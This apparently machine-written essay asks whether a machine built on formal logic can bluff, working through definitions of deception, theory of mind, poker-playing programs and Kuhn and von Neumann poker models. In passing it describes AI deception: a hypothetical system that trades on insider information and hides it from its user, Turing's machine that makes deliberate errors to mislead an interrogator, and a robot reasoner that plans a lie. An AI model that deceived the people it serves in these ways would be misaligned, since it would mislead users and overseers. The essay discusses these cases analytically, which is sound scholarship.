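# Can a Machine Built on Formal Logic Bluff?

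## What counts as a bluff, and what counts as a logical machine

A bluff is a move that presents a player's position as stronger than it is, made when the opponent cannot see the real position. For example, a poker player might bet heavily on a worthless hand. An old argument holds that a machine that follows logic or fixed rules cannot bluff, because bluffing takes psychology, unpredictability or an intention to mislead. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Kuhn noted that people generally think the psychological side of poker, including bluffing, puts the game beyond mathematics. He replied that poker clearly falls within game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Both "bluff" and "logical machine" are less precise terms than they seem, and how far the old argument holds depends on how they are defined.

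### Hidden cards

Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole board. A hurried opponent may fall for an unsound attack, but everything needed to refute it is visible on the board. Poker is a game of imperfect information because players cannot see everything that matters to their choice.

Suppose Ruth and Sam are in the last round of betting in a hand of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five that lie face up on the table. Ruth holds the seven and six of hearts. She needed one more heart for a flush but didn't get it, and she doesn't even have a pair. Sam has a pair of jacks, and the pot contains 100 chips. If both players showed their cards, Sam would win. Ruth bets 80. Sam can call, which means matching the 80 and comparing hands, or fold and give up the pot. He thinks she may well have a pair of kings, so he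 folds. Ruth takes the pot without showing her cards.

If the cards had been face up, the bet would have been pointless, because Sam would have called and won Ruth's 80 chips. The economist Sobel (2020) bases his definition of bluffing on this comparison in *Lying and Deception in Games*. His model has a Sender, who knows the true state of affairs (here, Ruth's cards), and a Receiver, who sees only the Sender's message (the bet). A move is a "charade" if some other move would have served the Sender better against a Receiver who knew the true state. A bluff is a charade that also deceives. So players who respond as well as possible to each other never bluff in a game of perfect information. Sobel's term is broader than the card player's, which covers only weakness passed off as strength, because it also includes playing a strong hand timidly to draw the opponent in.

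### Bluffing, lying and deceiving

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person while believing it to be false and intending that person to believe it. A statement requires language or another sign with a conventional meaning, such as a nod or Morse code. Wearing a wig or faking a smile is not making a statement, so it cannot be lying.

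A bet, like the wig, can deceive without being a lie. Sobel grants that a bet is an indirect statement about the quality of a hand, but natural language does not fix its meaning, so a bluff need not include a lie. When Ruth pushes forward 80 chips, she commits to risking them, but no convention makes the gesture mean "I have a pair of kings". If she had said those words aloud, she would have made a false statement as well as a bluff. In Cheat, players lay cards face down and announce their rank, so a bluff there is a false statement. Whether it is also a lie is open to dispute. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that a liar must in some way guarantee the truth of what he says. On his account, two hardened negotiators who expect false figures from each other do not lie, because neither gives that guarantee. By the same reasoning, a player who bluffs in Cheat would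 not be lying.

Deceiving someone doesn't require a statement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the example of feints in sport, and the encyclopedia gives Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Deception does require that someone end up with a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. A bluff is more like a lie in this respect, since Ruth would still have bluffed if Sam had called, though her bluff would have failed.

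*The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception that is permissible in poker, where players know it is part of the game, and argues that everyday life lacks this shared knowledge.

The "false belief" is seldom a certainty. Sam only thought it likely enough that Ruth had kings. Sobel's definition of deception allows for this, as an example shows. Suppose Ruth's hand is strong half the time, and she bets all her strong hands and half her weak ones, checking (passing without a bet) with the rest. Out of every four hands, she then makes two strong bets, one weak bet and one weak check. If Sam knows her habits, he correctly believes that a bet has a two in three chance of meaning strength, and that a check always means weakness. So when she bets a weak hand, he thinks there is only a one in three chance that she is weak, whereas a check would have made him certain of it.

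In Sobel's notation, a message *m* is deceptive if there is another available message *n* such that

µ(· | *m*) = *p* µ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ, with *p* less than 1.

Here µ(· | *m*) is the Receiver's belief after *m*. The belief after *n* gives the true state a positive probability, and ρ is a belief that gives it zero probability. In Ruth's case, *m* is the bet, *n* is the check, and *p* is one third. So Sam can know her habits perfectly, reason without error, and still be deceived on a particular hand.

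Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving must be deliberate. The traditional definition requires intent, and many writers use "mislead" for accidental cases, but Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow unintentional deception. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis.

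Intentional deception is conduct chosen to make someone else believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Behavioural deception is conduct that tends to produce a false belief in someone else and benefits the deceiver, whatever the deceiver's mental state. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adopts a behavioural definition that leaves out mental states and requires a signaller, a signal, a receiver, an action by the receiver, a benefit to the signaller, and time. Ruth's bet has all of these elements, since she bets, Sam folds, and she takes the pot. Steffi's slip is not behavioural deception, because she gains nothing by it.

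Ruth's bet meets both definitions. Now suppose a friend who has never played poker takes her seat, with a card of instructions that reads "seven and six of hearts, no flush: bet 80". The friend obeys, Sam folds, and the friend keeps the winnings. This is still behavioural deception, but it is not clearly intentional deception by the friend, who does not know what the bet suggests to Sam and is not trying to make him believe anything. If anyone intended to mislead Sam, it was Ruth when she wrote the card. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the same point with a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script.

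Shkolnikov also describes a system with even less purpose behind it than the script. One coin toss decides whether it will trade on insider information, and another decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in it favours concealment over honesty. Ruth, by contrast, put the bet on her instruction card because bets like that win chips. A machine that plays from a stored table of moves is much more like the friend than the coins. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine could ever have an intention of its own.

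### Orders of belief

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. These attributions can nest, and the order of a belief is the depth of the nesting.

A human bluffer seems to keep track of several layers of belief. Ruth believes that her hand is weak, which is a first-order belief because it is about cards. She also believes that Sam will think her hand is strong, which is a second-order belief because it is about his belief. If Sam is wary, she may also form a third-order belief about what he thinks she thinks. For example, if he suspects that she takes him for a timid player, he will expect her to bluff and will call.

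An old joke, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, depends on the same nesting of beliefs. Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar because he thinks Pavel named Pinsk, his real destination, to make Trofim believe he was going to Minsk. Trofim's complaint only makes sense as a belief about what Pavel expected Trofim to believe.

*Logic in the Lab* (2013) writes such attributions in epistemic logic, a formal language for reasoning about knowledge. "Bob knows that Alice knows that *p*" becomes K<sub>Bob</sub>K<sub>Alice</sub>*p*, and the number of Ks is the order, here two. The paper notes that both adults and children have trouble applying second-order reasoning in games. *Suspicion-Agent* (2023), which had the language model GPT-4 play cards, defines the orders differently. In that paper, first-order theory of mind means guessing the opponent's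 hand from the opponent's bets, and second-order means working out how one's own actions will influence the opponent. It associates bluffing with the second order.

Some writers make this kind of modelling a condition of deceiving. For Sobel, lying requires only a statement that contradicts a fact, but deception requires theory of mind, because the Sender must model how the audience will interpret her behaviour. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) makes a similar claim about games in which players conceal which side they are on. A player on the red team may see a piece called the general and act on what it sees. Red should expect the move to reveal its allegiance if it believes blue knows that red can see the general, but may go undetected if it believes blue is unaware of this. The paper limits its agents to second-order theory of mind, citing earlier work in which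 deeper levels brought little further benefit.

Ruth's friend is an awkward case for any such condition, because the friend represents nothing about Sam's beliefs and Sam still folds. A successful bluff may therefore not require the thinking that a human bluffer appears to do.

### Strategies with and without chance

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation a player could meet. A pure strategy specifies one move for each situation. A mixed strategy gives the possible moves set probabilities, for instance "with a missed flush, bet one time in four and otherwise check". The player then needs a source of chance to pick each move, such as a die, the second hand of a watch or a random-number generator, but the plan stays fixed.

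An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If Ruth never bluffed, Sam would learn to fold whenever she bet, and she would profit by starting to bluff. If she bet every worthless hand, Sam would learn to call, and she would profit by bluffing less. Against a good opponent, the right bluffing frequency lies somewhere between these extremes and can be calculated.

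Bluffing does not seem to require a random choice. In *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, Norman describes an equilibrium in a simple model of poker by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. The first player bets with high and low hands, checks with middling ones, and never randomises. The opponent still cannot tell whether a bet means a high hand or a low one, because the cards are dealt at random. This equilibrium seems to contradict Sobel, who writes that bluffs do not arise in pure-strategy equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

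The conflict comes mostly from the definitions. Sobel's test counts a bet on a low hand as deceptive only if another move would have brought the opponent closer to the truth. A check would not do that in this model, because it would suggest a middling hand. In the ordinary sense, though, the bet is a bluff, and a pure strategy produces it. Norman adds that this equilibrium disappears once the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In his solution for that case, the player bluffs with low hands using a mixed strategy.

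### Two senses of "built on formal logic"

In the narrow sense, a machine built on formal logic is a logic-based program, one that infers its moves from axioms or rules stated explicitly in a formal language. Fowler, Thieme and Licato described such a reasoner in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes* (2017). Their formal language, the cognitive event calculus, has symbols for what an agent believes, knows, intends and says, so that B(*a*, *t*, φ) means "agent *a* believes φ at time *t*". They imagine a robot that guards a laboratory, holds the key and has orders to avoid conflict. A would-be thief asks to be let in, claiming to be a friend of someone who works there. With inference rules for deception added to the calculus, an automatic reasoner can derive by proof a plan in which the robot pretends that it no longer has the key. This is a lie but not a bluff, because it makes the robot's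 position look weaker than it is.

In the broad sense, any digital program counts as a logical machine, because it follows definite rules from one step to the next. That includes programs that nobody would describe as reasoning from axioms. Shkolnikov describes the steps for a language model, a neural network trained on text to predict and produce it. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program may then take the token with the highest score, in which case it "applies a fixed rule to the model's scores", as Shkolnikov puts it. Or it may draw a token at random, with odds that the scores determine. Either way, the procedure is definite and need not contain an axiom about cards.

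An argument that logical machines cannot bluff can shift unnoticed between the two senses of "logical machine". A theorem prover that bluffed would refute the claim in both senses, since every logic-based program is also a digital program. A neural network that bluffs refutes it only in the broad sense, so someone who had theorem provers in mind could accept the result and still hold the claim.

Four kinds of player are relevant to the question. Logic-based programs infer their moves from axioms, and closely related rule-based programs follow hand-written instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". A computed-equilibrium player follows a strategy, at or near equilibrium, that an algorithm has calculated in advance. A self-play learner starts with little or no strategy and improves by playing against copies of itself. A language model reads a text description of the game and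 answers with a move.

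## The argument that a logical machine cannot bluff

In popular fiction, the perfectly logical android cannot see why a poker player would bet on a worthless hand. People who seriously claim that a logical machine cannot bluff seldom give their reasons. Turing (1950) proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including make mistakes, fall in love and enjoy strawberries and cream. He noted that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which did one narrow job and had very little storage.

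Bluffing would fit easily on Turing's list. At least four arguments, based on truth, predictability, judgement and intention, could support the claim that machines can't bluff. They need to be assessed separately because evidence against one may not weaken another.

### Truth

The simplest argument starts from the fact that valid inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

1. A logical machine puts forward only what it has validly derived from premises it accepts as true.
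2. It must therefore accept as true everything it puts forward.
3. A bluffer puts forward something she takes to be false.
4. Therefore a logical machine cannot bluff.

Edgar Allan Poe reasoned in much this way about a touring chess-playing "machine", as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky recounts in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. Poe argued that the machine had to be a fraud because it sometimes lost, whereas a real machine would be perfectly logical and never make a mistake. There was indeed a man hidden inside, but Poe's reason was a bad one. Minsky answers that Poe confused how a machine works inside with how it behaves. A program can follow its rules exactly and still play terrible chess, because there is, as Minsky writes, "nothing to prevent us from using logical language to describe illogical reasoning".

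Turing had drawn a similar distinction. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault, which an ideal machine by definition doesn't have. An "error of conclusion" is a false output, such as "0 = 1", and even a machine in perfect working order can produce one once its outputs have meaning.

Turing also described a machine with a reason to give wrong answers. In his test, an interrogator might try to expose the computer by setting it sums, since no person is as accurate. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". This is deception but not a bluff, because the machine makes itself look worse at arithmetic than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that the machine's whole object in the game is to lead the interrogator to a false conclusion.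 The entry allows that some machines might refuse to lie on moral grounds, and the question "Are you a machine?" would quickly expose them. On that view, machines might differ in whether they are truthful.

The argument from truth also depends on mistaking a bet for a line in a proof. Suppose a theorem prover has Ruth's worthless hand, with 100 chips in the pot and a possible bet of 80, and one of its premises is that Sam folds to such bets half the time. If it checks, it wins nothing, because Sam has the better cards. If it bets, it wins 100 chips half the time and loses 80 the other half, for an average gain of 10. Given the goal of winning as many chips as possible on average, it concludes that it should bet. Every line of the proof may be true, including "my hand is worthless", and the bet still misleads Sam. The goal is essential because without one, Minsky remarks, a logical system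 would just produce pointless truths such as "A implies A".

The argument is plausible because it relies on the narrow sense of "logical machine", but its conclusion is about computers in general. Premise 1 is the empirical one. It is about how such machines are built, so a single logic-based program that derived a misleading move would refute it. Fowler, Thieme and Licato described a reasoner that already comes close, since it proves that a robot should pretend to have lost its key. Logicians have also developed formal languages that can represent lies.

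### Predictability

A machine that could mislead might still be too predictable to get away with it.

1. A machine with fixed rules always makes the same move in the same situation.
2. An observant opponent can therefore learn to predict its moves.
3. A bluff fails if the opponent predicts it.
4. Therefore a machine's bluffs fail against an observant opponent.

Poe's detective story "The Purloined Letter" shows how a predictable player can be beaten. In it, a schoolboy wins every marble in the school at "even and odd", a game in which one player hides some marbles in his hand and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd. The boy wins by judging how cunning his opponent is. A simpleton who held an even number last time will switch to odd, so the boy guesses odd. A slightly cleverer opponent will think of switching, decide that this is too obvious and stay with even, so the boy guesses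 even.

The boy would guess right only half the time against an opponent who chose by tossing a coin, because the choice would not depend on anything the boy could work out.

Critics of machine intelligence disagree about whether a computer can choose at random. Byers and Schleifer argued in *Mathematics, Morality & Machines* (*Philosophy Now*, 2010) that a computer's random numbers "are not random at all", because a deterministic procedure generates them. Lubet accepted in *Here's Betting a Computer Can't Play Poker* (2016) that a program can include true randomness, but denied that it can play poker.

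For bluffing, though, the numbers need only be unpredictable to the opponent. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a new number. His challenge was not a proof, and an opponent might well be able to predict a badly designed generator. But the example shows why premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Turing thought the mistake came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He said machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do.

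Premise 3 is also ambiguous. A bluff fails if the opponent can identify it when it happens, but Sam could know Ruth's betting habits perfectly and still be unable to tell when she is bluffing.

The argument conflates simple hand-written rules with rules in the broad sense, which every digital program follows. An opponent who saw enough hands turned face up might learn a simple rule, such as "always bet a missed flush", in an evening. But a program's rules can be too complicated to learn from play, or can depend on numbers the opponent never sees.

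Premise 2 is empirical and can be tested by giving strong players plenty of time to study a machine. From 11 to 30 January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a rival program, records that Libratus won. Konnikova notes in *The Deck Is Not Rigged*, however, that the professionals could not use the opponent-analysis software they relied on in online games, and that Libratus revised its strategy overnight to repair weaknesses they seemed to have found.

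Despite its overnight revisions, Libratus was in the broad sense a machine with fixed rules, and four experts could not predict it well enough to win. Turing had explained how a learning machine can change and still have fixed rules. Learning changes only lesser rules, he wrote, while the rules that govern the whole process stay the same. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

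### Judgement

Another argument holds that bluffing takes an understanding of people that no rules can supply.

1. Bluffing well depends on judging a particular person at a particular moment.
2. No set of rules can capture that kind of judgement.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. Therefore a machine cannot bluff well.

Poe's detective, Dupin, comes close to this view when he explains how a government minister outwitted the Paris police. The minister knew the police would search every hidden nook for a letter he had stolen, so he left it in plain sight in a card rack, soiled and torn to look worthless. Dupin says the minister could do this because he was a poet as well as a mathematician, and that "as mere mathematician, he could not have reasoned at all".

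A remark attributed to John von Neumann can be read as supporting this argument. In *The Long Childhood*, an episode of the 1973 television series *The Ascent of Man*, the mathematician Jacob Bronowski recalled asking von Neumann, during a wartime taxi ride in London, whether the theory of games was about games like chess. Von Neumann said no. He called chess "a well-defined form of computation", with a right procedure in every position even if nobody could find it, whereas real games, like real life, consisted of bluffing.

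Von Neumann was contrasting games that have a right move in every position with games that don't, and he thought mathematics applied to both. The contrast need not mean that bluffing is beyond computation. Bronowski went on to say that von Neumann's own book had a chapter on poker and bluffing that was covered with equations, and mathematicians have since proved that the best strategies for simple forms of poker include bluffs.

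Von Neumann's remark survives in two versions. On television, Bronowski reported him as saying that players ask themselves what the other man is going to do. In the book of the series, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes*, they ask "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". This second question is about the other man's beliefs, and it requires a higher order of belief than predicting his next move. According to Today in Science History, the words are presumably a recollection rather than an exact quotation, so they can't show which question von Neumann had in mind.

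Byers and Schleifer applied the argument to bridge, a card game in which two pairs of partners bid on how many rounds, or tricks, they will win and then play out the hand with some cards hidden. They accepted that computers had mastered chess, but predicted that computers would "never play high-level bridge as experienced humans can". They said good players rely on "table feel", which includes noticing tiny pauses when others bid, and on judgement, which is not a rule-based procedure.

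Twelve years later, the French company NukkAI held a contest in Paris between its program NooK and eight world champions. According to ZME Science (2022), NooK and the champions each played separately against a pair of robots, which were the best available but weaker than human experts. The contest covered 800 deals, and NooK won 67 of the 80 sets of ten. *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022) reported that NooK had defeated some of the world's top players, though it did not play against them directly. The contest left out the bidding, and table feel could hardly have helped anyone against robots.

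The result is therefore evidence against the prediction for one part of the game, but it provides little evidence about the rest. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) still described bridge as a game in which AI had made little progress for over 25 years. The success in Paris is also awkward for Byers and Schleifer because NooK was closer to a logic-based program than most modern game-playing systems are. Brogan explains in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that NooK was based on probabilistic inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that combines logical rules with probabilities.

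The phrase "as experienced humans can" also makes the prediction ambiguous. If it refers to the standard of play, results can refute the prediction. If it means that a computer will never play the way a human does, a computer could win every tournament without refuting the prediction. The same article predicted that programmers would never get computers to simulate human linguistic competence, a claim that looks much weaker now that language models can hold long conversations.

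Turing agreed with part of premise 2. He thought it impossible to write "rules of conduct", instructions that a person can consciously follow, for every eventuality. His example was a traffic light that shows red and green together. He distinguished these rules from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People may be subject to laws of behaviour even if they have no complete set of rules of conduct.

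The argument from judgement confuses two senses of "rules". Premise 2 is plausible if "rules" means instructions that a programmer could write down. Premise 3 is true of all machines only if "rules" is used in the broad sense, which includes any regularities that govern how a machine works. A learning machine need not follow rules that anyone wrote, and Turing expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

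Premise 1 is empirical, and poker tests it better than bridge does. In *The poker machine*, Harford (2006) quoted the leading professional Howard Lederer as saying that "psychology trumps game theory", because most opponents are weak players and a professional wins by taking advantage of their worst moments. The results of matches against machines at the time were consistent with his view. In Las Vegas in 2005, the professional Phil Laak quickly beat both the winner of a robot championship and a program from the University of Alberta.

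But Harford also described Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker in 2000. Ferguson used computers to work out which hands to bluff with and how often, and he memorised tables of the results. He paid little attention to other players' nervous tics. He needed a lucky last card to win the title, but he went on to build one of the best tournament records of his generation. So a person can bluff well while relying mainly on calculation.

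Libratus went further by beating professionals without seeing their faces. That month, *Poker is about to be tackled by AI*, a blog post from REINS, a research project on intelligent systems, divided poker into calculating chances, adapting to opponents and psychological trickery. It suggested that a machine's superiority in the first two could make up for its lack of the third. This may preserve the idea that human players have a social intelligence that machines lack, but it does not preserve the claim that machines cannot bluff well. Harford points out that a player who never bluffs will never win a big pot, so if a machine can beat experts without psychological trickery, bluffing well does not require it.

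Konnikova, a psychologist and professional poker player, was still unconvinced in 2020 and concluded that the most human part of games "remains to be conquered". She had noted that Libratus could not play several opponents at once, play live or win every time, but by then a successor, Pluribus, could play against five opponents. Lederer may still be right that reading people wins more money from weak players. Comparing winnings could test that, but it would measure how well machines exploit weak players, not whether they can bluff.

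### Intention

The last argument would survive even if machines won every hand.

1. To bluff is to act in order to make someone believe something that one takes to be false.
2. A machine has no intentions.
3. Therefore nothing a machine does is a bluff, however much it looks like one.

Lubet, a law professor who has written a book on poker, made a similar argument nine months before the Libratus match. He wrote that a computer cannot fear losing money, so it and its human opponent "are not playing the same game". However well a program did, it would produce "only a facsimile of real poker". Jack Straus, a professional, bluffed by frightening opponents into folding good hands, and Lubet said that this would not work on a computer.

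That example is about bluffing a machine, which is different from a machine bluffing. Ruth's bet worked because Sam was afraid of losing 80 chips, not because of her own nerves. Programs can also be bluffed, because a program cannot see its opponent's cards and will sometimes fold the better hand unless it calls every bet. Lubet himself says that the aim of poker is to manipulate opponents into making costly mistakes, and a machine without fear can do that.

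*In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) makes a more general objection that does not depend on fear. It calls the machine "a purely syntactic device", one that handles symbols without regard to their meaning, and concludes that the machine makes no meaningful decisions when it plays chess or checkers. If that is right, the machine makes no meaningful decisions at poker either.

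Turing had answered a similar objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could know that anyone else had a mind. He preferred to question the machine, as an examiner questions a student to find out whether she understands a subject or has only memorised it.

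He also noticed that claims about what machines can never do are often the argument from consciousness in disguise. When critics hear how a machine could do the thing, they tend to dismiss the method as mechanical and therefore "rather base". A critic does something similar with bluffing by saying that machines will lose at poker and then, when they win, that it isn't real poker.

This argument applies equally to a theorem prover and a neural network, so it doesn't depend on formal logic. It shifts between two meanings of "bluff". Ruth's friend with the instruction card bluffs in the ordinary sense, but probably not in a sense that requires intentional deception.

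A machine's success at cards cannot refute the argument, because people who defend it already accept that a machine's play may look exactly like bluffing. Whether premise 2 can be tested depends on what an intention is. If an intention only requires representing what an opponent believes and choosing a move for its effect on that belief, researchers could refute the premise by finding a program that does this. If it requires conscious experience, there is no agreed test for whether a machine has such experience.

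## The mathematics of bluffing

Mathematicians began to analyse bluffing before anyone had built an electronic computer. According to Stanford's *Von Neumann and the Development of Game Theory*, the French mathematician Émile Borel discussed it in papers he published in 1921, and John von Neumann later set out to formalise it. Their models contain only the rules of a small card game, the payoffs and the chances of the deal, with nothing about the players' psychology, yet in each of them the best strategy includes bluffs.

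### Three-card poker

Kuhn's simplified poker is small enough to solve by hand. The pack has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Suppose Sam acts first and Ruth second. Each puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws a card, and the third card stays hidden. Any bet is also one chip. A hand can go in five ways:

| Sam | Ruth | Sam again | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | – | higher card wins 1 |
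| checks | bets | folds | Ruth wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | – | Sam wins 1 |
| bets | calls | – | higher card wins 2 |

Kuhn counted 27 pure strategies for the first player and 64 for the second, but most of them contain obvious errors. Nobody should call with the 1, which always loses, or fold the 3, which always wins. Betting with the 2 gains nothing, because an opponent with the 1 will fold and an opponent with the 3 will call. If Sam checks and Ruth has the 3, she should bet.

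That leaves Ruth to decide how often to bluff with a 1 after Sam checks and how often to call with a 2 after Sam bets.

To find the bluffing rate, suppose Sam has checked with a 2 and Ruth has bet. If he folds, he loses 1 chip. If he calls, he wins 2 when she has the 1 and loses 2 when she has the 3. So calling leaves him 3 chips better off against a bluff and 1 chip worse off against a 3. The deal makes the two cards equally likely, and Ruth always bets the 3. If she bets the 1 with probability *q*, calling and folding are equally good for Sam when

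3*q* = 1, so *q* = 1/3.

If Ruth bluffed less often than this, Sam would do best to fold every 2, and she would then profit by bluffing more. If she bluffed more often, he would call with every 2, and her bluffs would lose money. One in three is the only rate at which neither of them has a reason to change. Chris Ferguson, the poker champion whom Harford described, and the mathematician Thomas Ferguson call this reasoning the Indifference Principle. In *The Endgame in Poker*, they explain that a player facing an opponent who mixes strategies should make that opponent indifferent between them.

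Similar reasoning gives the calling rate. Suppose Sam has a 1. If he checks, he loses 1 chip whichever card Ruth has. If he bets, he loses 2 chips against the 3. Against the 2, he wins 1 if Ruth folds and loses 2 if she calls. If she calls with probability *r*, his average result from betting is

½(−2) + ½[(1 − *r*) − 2*r*] = −(1 + 3*r*)/2.

This equals −1, the result of checking, when *r* = 1/3. So Ruth should call with a 2 one time in three. If she called less often, Sam could profit by betting every 1.

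Kuhn proved that this is Ruth's only optimal strategy, whereas Sam has a whole family of them. Let *g* be the probability that Sam bets a 3 immediately instead of checking in the hope that Ruth will bet. He may choose any *g* from 0 to 1, provided that he

- bets a 1 with probability *g*/3, and
- calls with a 2, after checking, with probability (*g* + 1)/3.

If *g* is 0, Sam always checks first and never bluffs. If *g* is 1, he bets every 3 and bluffs with a third of his 1s. He has this freedom because a 3 wins him 7/6 of a chip on average against Ruth's best play, whether he bets it or checks it.

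The value of the game is easiest to work out when *g* is 0. These are Sam's average results for the six equally likely deals:

| Sam's card | Ruth's card | Sam's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | +2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18, the value Kuhn states. Sam loses about one chip every 18 hands, which Kuhn attributes to Sam having to act first.

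Kuhn's payoffs also show how much Ruth would lose by never bluffing. Suppose she never bluffed but still called with a third of her 2s. If Sam knew this, he would fold every 2 when she bet and would bet every 3, and he would win 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing it. Bluffing with every 1 would be even worse for her. Sam would call with every 2, check every 3 so that she would bluff with her 1s, and win 1/6 of a chip per hand.

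Kuhn found, however, that when the bet is twice the ante, Ruth can play optimally without ever bluffing. When she holds the 1, Sam holds the 3 half the time, and she loses two extra chips by bluffing. Even if Sam always folds the 2, she gains only two chips in the other half of the hands, so the bluff breaks even at best.

### Bet size and bluffing rate

Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a more general situation, which they call Basic Endgame. Ruth has a certain winner with probability *P* and otherwise a certain loser. The pot contains *K* chips, and she can bet *b*. She bets all her winners. Unless winners are very common, she should bluff with each losing hand with probability

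*b*/(*K* + *b*) × *P*/(1 − *P*).

The share of bluffs among her bets is then

*b*/(*K* + 2*b*).

This share does not depend on *P*. Sam risks *b* chips to win *K* + *b*, so calling breaks even when Ruth makes *b* bluffs for every *K* + *b* bets with a winner. Sam should fold with probability *b*/(*K* + *b*), which makes Ruth's bluffs break even.

In the hand with the missed flush, Ruth bet 80 chips into a pot of 100. If her hands in that position were either certain winners or certain losers, 80/260 of her bets, or about 31%, should be bluffs. Sam should fold four times in nine, so that her bluff gains nothing on average. When he folded half the time, it gained an average of 10 chips.

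| Bet | Share of bets that should be bluffs | How often the opponent should fold |
|---|---|---|
| half the pot | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 80% of the pot | 4/13 | 4/9 |
| the whole pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| twice the pot | 2/5 | 2/3 |

Kuhn's game fits the half-pot row because the antes make a pot of two chips and the bet is one. After a check, Ruth bets every 3 and a third of her 1s, so a quarter of those bets are bluffs. Card Player, a poker magazine, gives the same formula and the same 25% for a half-pot bet.

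*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a bluffing rate of one in six losing hands for a player who makes a pot-sized bet and holds the winning hand a quarter of the time. Over 240 hands, that player would have 60 winners and 180 losers. The player would bet all 60 winners and bluff with 30 of the losers, so a third of the 90 bets would be bluffs.

The player should bluff much more when another round of betting is to come. Under Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas for two rounds of pot-sized bets, the same player bluffs with 75 of the 180 losing hands in the first round and bluffs again with 30 of them in the second. More than half of the first-round bets are therefore bluffs. They work because an opponent who calls may face a second, larger bet.

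Ruth should bet every hand if she has a winner often enough. When she has 80 chips to bet into a pot of 100, that means *P* must be at least 9/13, or about 69%. "Always bet" is a simple fixed rule, and Sam gains nothing by knowing it, because Ruth has too many winners for calling to be profitable.

### Bluffing without a random choice

Borel and von Neumann replaced the cards with numbers. Each player is dealt a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. In both models each player antes one chip. Ruth now acts first and may bet a fixed amount. If she bets, Sam can call or fold. In the examples below the bet is two chips, the size of the pot.

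In Borel's model, *la relance*, Ruth gives up the pot if she does not bet. Ferguson and Ferguson show in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* that Sam should call with any hand above 1/2, and Ruth should bet every hand above 1/2 and half of the hands below it. Against Sam's best play, it makes no difference which half she chooses. She could toss a coin each time, or follow a fixed rule and bet every hand between 1/4 and 1/2. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend the fixed rule because Sam may mistakenly call with a poor hand, and Ruth will beat him more often if her bluffing hands are better.

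Von Neumann's model is closer to real poker because Ruth can check and compare hands for the antes. Her best strategy is to bet hands below 1/9 and above 7/9 and check everything in between. Sam calls with hands above 5/9. Ruth wins 1/9 of a chip per deal on average.

The thresholds come from three indifference conditions. Let *a* and *b* be Ruth's lower and upper thresholds and *c* Sam's. Counting chips already in the pot as belonging to neither player, the conditions are

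- 4*a* = 2(1 − *b*), so that Sam is indifferent between calling and folding at *c*;
- 2*c* − 2(1 − *c*) = 2*a*, so that Ruth is indifferent between betting and checking at *a*;
- 2*b* − *c* = 1, so that Ruth is indifferent between betting and checking at *b*.

The solution is *a* = 1/9, *b* = 7/9 and *c* = 5/9.

Ruth bluffs with her very worst hands because she gives up the least by not checking them. A hand of 0.4 wins 40% of the time if she checks, while a hand of 0.05 wins only 5% of the time. The two hands are equally good as bluffs, because Sam folds everything below 5/9 and beats either of them when he calls.

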